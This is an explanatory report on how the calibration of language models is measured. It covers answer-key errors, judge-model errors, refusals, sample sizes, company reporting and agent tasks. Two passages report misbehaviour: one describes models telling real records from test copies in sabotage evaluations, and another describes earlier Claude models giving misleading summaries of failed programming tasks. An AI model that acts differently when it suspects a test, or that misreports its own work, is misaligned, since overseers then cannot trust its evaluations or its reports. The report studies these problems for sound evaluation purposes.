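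Connecting the points on each curve with straight lines gives the rival the same score as the example model, even though the rival's confidence can't identify any errors. The rival's curve has only two points, 60% accuracy with nothing rejected and 100% with everything rejected, so the line between them shows an improvement that no user could get.

In the study, agreement among four repeated answers ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. Token confidence scored 0.723 either way because it has almost no ties. Steps slightly underrate methods with ties, since a user could reject some of the tied answers at random. But agreement also had the lowest AUROC, 0.573, so last place seems more accurate than first. This fits agreement's earlier results, which were much weaker on multiple-choice law questions than on maths problems.

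### Wrong answer keys

Even a modest number of errors in the answer key can make a model look clearly overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to every answer, and 10% of the key's answers are wrong. If the model's mistakes never match the wrong entries, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and it will look nine points overconfident.

Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer marked wrong on their trivia questions. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. After the researchers made corrections and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. The corrected figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers didn't check the answers marked right.

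Tests that keep only questions models fail are especially likely to contain wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 10,000 questions, 2% of which have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 90% of the rest. The filter keeps 980 of the 9,800 questions with a correct key and nearly all of the 200 with a wrong one. About 17% of the questions in the final test would have a wrong key.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has this kind of filter, and experts dispute many of its answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18% after several experts had reviewed each question, and 25% if a single dissenting expert counted as disagreement. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry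 and biology answers were probably wrong. The exam's organisers argue that a single reviewer can miss important evidence, such as a decades-old paper. That is fair, but even their own figure is high enough to affect calibration scores considerably.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The table shows results for three models before and after the revision:

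| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 40% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 56% | 49% |

Calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, while the models' average confidence hardly changed. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from how the answers were marked. But wrong answer keys don't explain all the overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error of 49% is still close to the 52% it would have had if it had been certain of every answer.

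The revised answer key may also make models' scores too high. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find errors and propose corrections, so even though human experts made the final decisions, the new answers may match common model answers too often.

The exam's organisers maintain their own corrected version, HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones in its September 2026 release. Comparing a model's scores on the original and that release therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

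### Errors in marking

Even with a perfect answer key, a person or program has to decide whether each reply matches it, and simple rules do this by comparing text. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient text match with an exact one, the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated and token confidence changed by 0.181 with the bare question and by 0.005 with the original prompt.

Marking rules based on shared words can also favour particular confidence methods. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that long replies often get both low token confidence and low marks from such rules, even when they are right. Confidence then seems to predict correctness because confidence and marks both vary with length. In that study, reply length did well as a confidence score under word-matching rules but came last when a language model did the marking.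 *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that answer length ranked in the top three on 31% of datasets, rising to 56% when the most favourable marking rule was chosen.

Language models are usually better judges, but they make mistakes too. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones, then:

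Measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

Suppose the judge marks 95% of correct answers as correct and 90% of wrong answers as wrong. A model that is 80% accurate will then appear to be 78% accurate, and one that is 30% accurate will appear to be 35.5% accurate. The judge's mistakes therefore make the stronger model look more overconfident than it is and the weaker model look less overconfident than it is.

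Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this using a sample that people have marked. The sample gives estimates of s and t, and solving the formula for a gives the corrected accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Their margins of error include the uncertainty from both the test and the human-marked sample.

The correction can fail if testers use the same s and t for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 78% but writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 98% of its right answers and rejects only 85% of its wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is 79.7%. Correcting this with the first model's rates gives 82%, which wrongly puts it ahead of the first model's 80%.

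### Refusals and unusable replies

Some replies contain no answer or no confidence score, and testers treat them very differently. Under HLE's instructions, the judge records a missing confidence score as 100%, so a model that declines to answer and gives no score is counted as certain and wrong.

A few such replies can greatly increase the measured calibration error. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 2,400 of 2,500 questions, never states 100% confidence, and declines the other 100. If the refusals form their own bin, the ECE is 4%, but the root-mean-square error that HLE reports is √0.04, or 20%. ConfidenceBench's rule for refusals adds no calibration error on average.

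Many researchers leave out replies in which the model refuses to answer or doesn't state its confidence. This is reasonable when such replies are rare and unrelated to how hard the question is, but often they are neither. Kim and Kang dropped about 10% of one model's replies on a set of misconception questions, mostly because long answers reached the length limit before the model stated its confidence. The remaining replies may not represent the model's performance on the full set. It is clearest to report refusals separately and give scores with and without them.

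### How many answers are enough?

Chance alone can produce a large gap between confidence and accuracy. For a group of n independent answers with a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model gets 80% of 20 answers right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 62% and 98%. Getting the standard error below 2 points takes more than 400 answers.

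A perfectly calibrated model that answers 20 questions at 90% confidence will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so an apparent overconfidence of ten points in a group that small may be due to chance. A reliability diagram with ten such groups would probably show at least one gap that large even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

For AUROC, the number of wrong answers can matter more than the total number of answers. Meyer and colleagues had only eight or nine wrong answers per model. With nine, each accounts for a ninth of the score, so one confident mistake can lower AUROC by up to 0.11.

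A comparison of two methods is more precise when both rate the same answers, because both then face the same easy and hard questions. Kim and Kang use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the original ones, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the difference between the methods. The spread of those differences gives the margin of error. Many published results don't include one. Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard gives a margin of error for accuracy, about two points for the top models, but not for calibration error.

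### What a report must state

Kim and Kang provide a checklist for comparisons of stated and token confidence. With additions for the other problems above, a report on any calibration test should state:

- The exact version of the model, its settings and the date of the test.
- The full prompt that produced the answers and, for token confidence, the full text before the answer and the method of combining token probabilities.
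- The version of the question set, and how the testers checked its answer key.
- The marking rule, or the judge model and its prompt, with the judge's error rates on a human-marked sample for each model.
- The number of refusals and unusable replies, and how they affect the scores.
- The formula for each score, including its bins and its treatment of ties.
- The number of right and wrong answers, with margins of error for each score and each comparison.

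Testers should also publish every reply with its confidence score and grade, unless the questions must stay private. Other teams could then try a different judge, set of bins or rule for refusals without running the model again. They would still need new runs to test whether the result depends on the prompt.

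## How well established are these methods?

Forecasting tests are the closest to being well established, because everyone forecasts the same events and the forecasts can be checked against what happened. Tests of short-answer calibration and abstention are mathematically sound, but testers run them in different ways, and AI companies rarely publish calibration scores for new models. Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure for long written answers or for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

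### What would make a method mature?

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (January 2024) considers AI evaluation a young field and compares its development with that of aviation. In a young field, like flying in the early 1900s, people try out procedures and define basic terms. Next, researchers, companies and governments informally agree on good practice, as they did in aviation between about 1920 and 1950. A mature field has formal standards, statistical estimates of its own reliability, and well-defined consequences for each result.

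Apollo also lists questions that a mature field can answer, such as what exactly a test measures and whether a rerun gives the same result. Five criteria based on that list suit tests of confidence:

- Settled mathematics: experts agree on what the score measures.
- A repeatable procedure: two teams testing the same model get about the same result.
- Stated statistical error: the score comes with a margin that covers luck.
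- Evidence about real use: the score predicts how the model behaves outside the test.
- Routine adoption: developers publish the score under shared rules.

Apollo was mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities, where testers want to know the most a model could do and a failed attempt proves little, since a better prompt might succeed. Calibration is easier to test in this respect because it is an average over many answers. Ordinary sampling statistics therefore apply, but testers don't always use them. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls it "surprisingly understudied" whether one model outscores another because it is better or because the choice of questions happened to favor it.

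*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) says that sciences refine their instruments over time, whereas AI developers rapidly build fixed benchmarks that they expect to be much less useful within months. In tests of confidence, the Brier score has lasted since 1950, but organisers keep revising or replacing the question sets, as they have with Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Each change makes it harder to tell whether models have become better calibrated or have just faced different questions.

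### How the methods compare

| Tests of | Mathematics | Repeatable procedure | Statistical error | Evidence about real use | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer calibration | Settled, though ECE has known faults | Partly: prompts and marking change the results | Easy to calculate, often left out | Weak: users rarely ask for a percentage | Common in research, rare in company reports |
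| Abstention | Settled once the penalty for errors is fixed | Partly: testers differ on what counts as declining | Easy to calculate | Moderate: users see when a model declines | Company reports and public leaderboards |
| Wording | Unsettled: a common score can reward hedging everything | Weak: results depend on a judge model | Hard: the judge makes errors too | Moderate: experiments with human readers | Research papers |
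| Forecasting | Settled | Strong: fixed questions, deadlines and outcomes | Often given, but related questions complicate it | Strong: the test is a real task | Long-running public tests |
| Coherence | Settled | Partly: paired questions can differ in meaning | Random variation can look like incoherence | Mixed: less coherent models often forecast worse | Research papers |
| Updating | Settled if the problem supplies every number | Good for artificial problems | Easy for artificial problems | Weak: real evidence rarely comes with likelihoods | Research papers |
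| Decisions | Settled if beliefs and payoffs are known | Weak: studies design their own games | Easy in simple games | Weak: real payoffs are rarely known | Research papers |
| Long answers and agent work | Unsettled, except for final outcomes | Weak: no agreed unit to score | Hard: errors are related and agent tasks are costly | Weak: most tests are short | Early research |

Forecasting is near the end of the middle stage on Apollo's scale, and short-answer calibration and abstention are earlier in that stage. The other methods are still at an early stage, although tests of coherence and updating are based on mathematics much older than language models.

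The evidence for most of these methods is weakest on whether test results hold in real use. The main studies of short-answer calibration compare results across question sets, and the results often differ. A more convincing study would test several models on a standard question set and on checkable questions from real users, to see whether the same models were overconfident on both. Forecasting tests largely avoid this problem because predicting an election is the same task in a test as in real life, but the standard questions include few rare events.

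Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (two versions of one model with different safeguards) includes results from British government testers, who showed models pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was real. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time and the older Claude Opus 4.7 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The records came from tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research, so the result doesn't show that models state their confidence differently when they suspect a test. But a quiz that asks for a percentage after every answer is probably one of the easiest tests to recognise.

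### Is adoption the only problem?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the methods for measuring calibration already exist and that the problem is getting people to use them. They say most current benchmarks already provide the only two things the standard scores need: a confidence value for each answer and a judgment of whether it is correct. Researchers would only have to choose a reasonable confidence signal, reuse their existing correctness judgments, and add a column to their results.

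Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's best example is machine translation. Researchers there have long had "quality estimation" programs, which predict how good a translation is without comparing it to a correct one. These predictions could serve as confidence scores, but papers rarely report them as a property of the translation model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this to convention rather than difficulty. They want major leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as seriously as missing training settings.

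Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are right that the formulas are ready, but they make the rest sound too easy. Benchmarks usually determine whether an answer is correct, but the tester has to obtain the model's confidence, and Kim and Kang showed that the result can depend heavily on how this is done. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that stated confidence depends on the prompt's wording and that benchmarks have no standard way of asking for it. If a leaderboard column mixed methods, readers would be likely to make comparisons that the scores don't justify. A team that tests all its models in the same way doesn't have this problem and could start reporting calibration now.

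Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that miscalibration damages research. Researchers use language models to judge other models, write training data, and select examples by confidence, but calibration doesn't always matter for these uses. If a judge model gives only verdicts, its mistakes bias a ranking regardless of its confidence. A researcher who keeps the 10% of examples with the highest confidence needs good discrimination, but the exact confidence values don't matter. Calibration matters when researchers use a fixed threshold, such as keeping every example with at least 90% confidence.

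### What company reports contain

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate the gap in adoption with public reports on nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine reports included results from dozens of capability and safety tests, but none included calibration results. The one exception they mention is the older GPT-4 report, which showed calibration before and after post-training. They say they may have missed isolated cases.

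Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a longer list. They checked 29 documents from ten developers, all published after the GPT-4 report, and found no calibration measurements, though some documents gave accuracy on factual questions. The two reviews overlap on only four models, so together they are good evidence that companies rarely report calibration when they release a model.

The two reviews are weaker evidence that companies don't measure calibration. OpenAI researchers, for example, published calibration results with SimpleQA, separately from any model's release. Neither review covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so they can't show whether OpenAI and Google have since changed their practice.

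Anthropic's June 2026 system card is newer than the Claude reports in either review. It describes factual hallucination as a problem of "knowledge-calibration", but its tests measure accuracy and abstention. The model answers questions from four sets without search tools, and the main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as in AA-Omniscience.

Anthropic's net score doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. Suppose two models each get 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and decline another 20. Anthropic's method would give both a net score of 40. The first model states 75% confidence in every answer, which is perfect calibration, since 60 of its 80 answers are right. The second states 99% confidence in every answer, so it is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

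The results are still useful. Mythos 5 had a clearly higher net score than Claude Opus 4.8 on all four sets because it got more questions right, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of them because it declined to answer more often. A user who can't check answers might well prefer Opus 4.8 for that reason, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

Two other tests in the card sound closer to calibration than they are:

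- One is called "Overconfidence". The model has to give the exact command for a piece of software that wasn't in its training data, and the right response is to admit that it doesn't know. Mythos 5 did this every time. The model never states a confidence, so this is a test of abstention.
- Another rates how well Claude follows Anthropic's written principles, which include being "calibrated". An older Claude model read about 1,000 conversations and rated honesty from −3 to +3. That single rating also covers truthfulness, deception and manipulation, so it can't show how often answers given with 90% confidence are right.

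The card's test of decision-making under uncertainty uses philosophical puzzles to find out which theory of rational choice Claude favours. It doesn't show whether Claude acts sensibly on its own probability estimates.

### Leaderboards that do report it

Public leaderboards do somewhat better than company reports. Hu and colleagues name two promising efforts: HELM, a broad set of language-model tests from 2022, and the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam. ConfidenceBench and ForecastBench also score confidence, and AA-Omniscience tests abstention.

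Some people outside a specialist field do measure calibration, but coverage is patchy. Even the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard omits calibration for some newer models. Leaderboards also depend on their organisers' time and money, whereas a developer could run the same test on every model before release.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues agree that everyone should report calibration, but they argue that the usual scores are no longer enough. Those scores come from classification, where a program picks one label from a fixed list. A language model also writes stories, plays roles, and decides whether to search the web. Hu and colleagues therefore propose four kinds of miscalibration, each of which compares something about the model with a target it should match:

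| Kind | What testers examine | Target | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Outputs over many runs | A distribution set by the prompt | Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may pick 7 over 60% of the time |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is right | A model confidently states that "strawberry" has two Rs |
| Distributional | The range of outputs | The range of valid answers | Children's stories set outside the West repeat the same clichés |
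| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability | Its actual success | A model spends nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 |

Semantic miscalibration is the ordinary kind, and the usual scores measure it well when answers are short.

Probabilistic miscalibration is also easy to measure, because the prompt specifies the correct distribution. If a model should pick 7 in 10% of runs but picks it in 60%, the total variation distance from the correct distribution is at least 0.5. Such errors matter for simulations and for agents that need to act unpredictably. They are a different problem from false confidence, since the models that failed to reproduce a biased coin had stated its bias correctly.

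Distributional miscalibration is harder to measure because it often has no agreed target. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which users implicitly revealed that they were Black while asking for college recommendations, and the models suggested historically Black colleges disproportionately often. A tester needs a reference to say how often would be right, such as the advice of human counsellors or the colleges that similar students attend. Hu and colleagues accept that the score depends on which reference is chosen. Measuring the variety of a model's output is worthwhile, but it lacks the independent outcome that makes ordinary calibration scores objective.

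The term "metacognitive miscalibration" conflates a model's confidence with its behavior. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 95% chance if it searches first. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each search deducts 0.05, the model should search, because the expected gain of 0.15 points exceeds the deduction. A model that doesn't search may have overestimated its accuracy from memory, underestimated how much searching helps, or learned in training to avoid searches. Only the first is overconfidence about its own knowledge. Similarly, a model may use 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 without having rated the sum as hard.

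Hu and colleagues make a similar point with a medical example. A model that settles on a diagnosis too early may be overconfident, or it may state low confidence but answer anyway because it favours giving an answer. They recommend testing the model on pairs of cases, one with enough information for a diagnosis and one without, and measuring both its confidence and whether it answers, asks for more information or declines. This design is good because it shows which of the two problems a model has.

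### Would better models solve the problem anyway?

Hu and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that the four kinds are separate problems with separate remedies, such as search tools for false claims and more random sampling for dull stories. They call these remedies patches, since a model with a search tool may make fewer mistakes but still not know which questions it could have answered without it. And if developers built a specialist model for each job, the program that chose between the specialists would need good judgment about its own choices.

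This reply doesn't show that the problems have a common cause. Hu and colleagues first say that their framework diagnoses failures and doesn't explain their causes, but later they write of a shared root that developers should target. A training method that improved one kind of calibration and thereby the others would be evidence of a shared root. Without such evidence, the separate remedies may be the right ones.

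The second objection is that calibration will improve as models become more capable. Hu and colleagues cite a study of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, in which errors built up during text generation at about the same rate regardless of model size. This is a reason to doubt that size alone will help, but the finding is about generating text, not confidence in answers. The evidence on confidence is more mixed. Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval, while most of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from higher accuracy. More capable models may be better calibrated, but finding out by how much requires measuring calibration separately from accuracy.

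The third objection is that users prefer direct answers, so some overconfidence is useful. Hu and colleagues respond that a system can have a reliable confidence score without displaying it. The system might use the score to decide when to search, ask a question or send a case to a person. Their response is convincing, and it means developers should test the score their system uses as well as the words users see.

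Hu and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense disagree less than their arguments suggest. The usual scores can work for answers that testers can mark right or wrong and still leave out much of what people now use models for. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call confidence in open-ended writing an unsolved problem, but they don't want it to delay reporting on answers that can be marked.

### Agents and long tasks

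The simplest way to test an agent's calibration is to ask it how likely it is to succeed at a whole task and then see whether it does. The usual calibration scores work here unchanged. Hu and colleagues recommend that agent benchmarks report this task-level calibration alongside the success rate, and say researchers still need to define calibration for a task's intermediate steps.

Slight overconfidence about each step can become large overconfidence about the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step independently has a 97% chance of going right. The chance of success is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. An agent that believes each step has a 99% chance would expect to succeed about 82% of the time.

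In real tasks, an agent can notice a mistake and fix it, so a wrong step doesn't always lead to failure. Its chance of success also depends on what it does next, including how carefully it checks its work. Many steps, such as opening one file before another, are neither right nor wrong. A tester could avoid some of these difficulties by asking the agent to estimate its chance of final success at fixed points, such as before the start, halfway through and at the end.

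Another problem is that agents often check their own work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. An agent that reviews its own program may therefore be too confident that the program is correct.

Confidence may also become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Hu and colleagues describe models that lose track of information from the middle of a conversation, then contradict it while sounding as certain as before. Calibration scores based on single questions can't detect this.

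Anthropic tests a related ability by showing a model the record of a programming task that went wrong, for instance because some tests still failed, and asking for a summary. The records came from earlier runs in which a model had given a misleading summary. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models tested. Anthropic believes the differences between models carry over to real use, but it calls this group of tests "toy" evaluations. It says their short length makes them less predictive of long tasks, where Claude is most likely to give misleading summaries.

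Cost is another obstacle. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a single agent task often costs hundreds of dollars, so testers have to use small samples, for which conventional statistics are unreliable. If each task costs $200, measuring an 80% success rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes 400 tasks and $80,000.

Rare actions are even harder to test. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration scores won't detect actions that models take with very low probability. One of Apollo Research's questions for a mature field is whether a test can support a claim such as "the bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 uses". If a bad action happens exactly that often, 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $6 million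 at $200 per run.

### Who could set a standard?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that most benchmarks lack only a community standard for reporting calibration. Like Hu and colleagues, they look mainly to benchmark organisers and conference reviewers to create one. OpenAI published calibration curves when it released GPT-4, and Hu and colleagues also want developers to resume this practice for model releases.

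Reviewers have little power over a company that releases a model without submitting a paper to a conference. Leaderboards may have more influence, because companies like to advertise high rankings. But a rule requiring companies to report calibration would also have to specify the details of the test, from the prompt to the treatment of refusals. Otherwise, a company could try several reasonable methods and publish the most flattering result.

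Neither proposal states how much miscalibration is too much. Apollo Research expects a mature field to define what follows from each result, which for calibration depends on how the model is used. An average gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy may be harmless in a tool that suggests which answers to check first, but dangerous in one that decides which medical cases a doctor never sees. A standard could therefore specify how companies measure calibration, while the rules for each use set the acceptable level.
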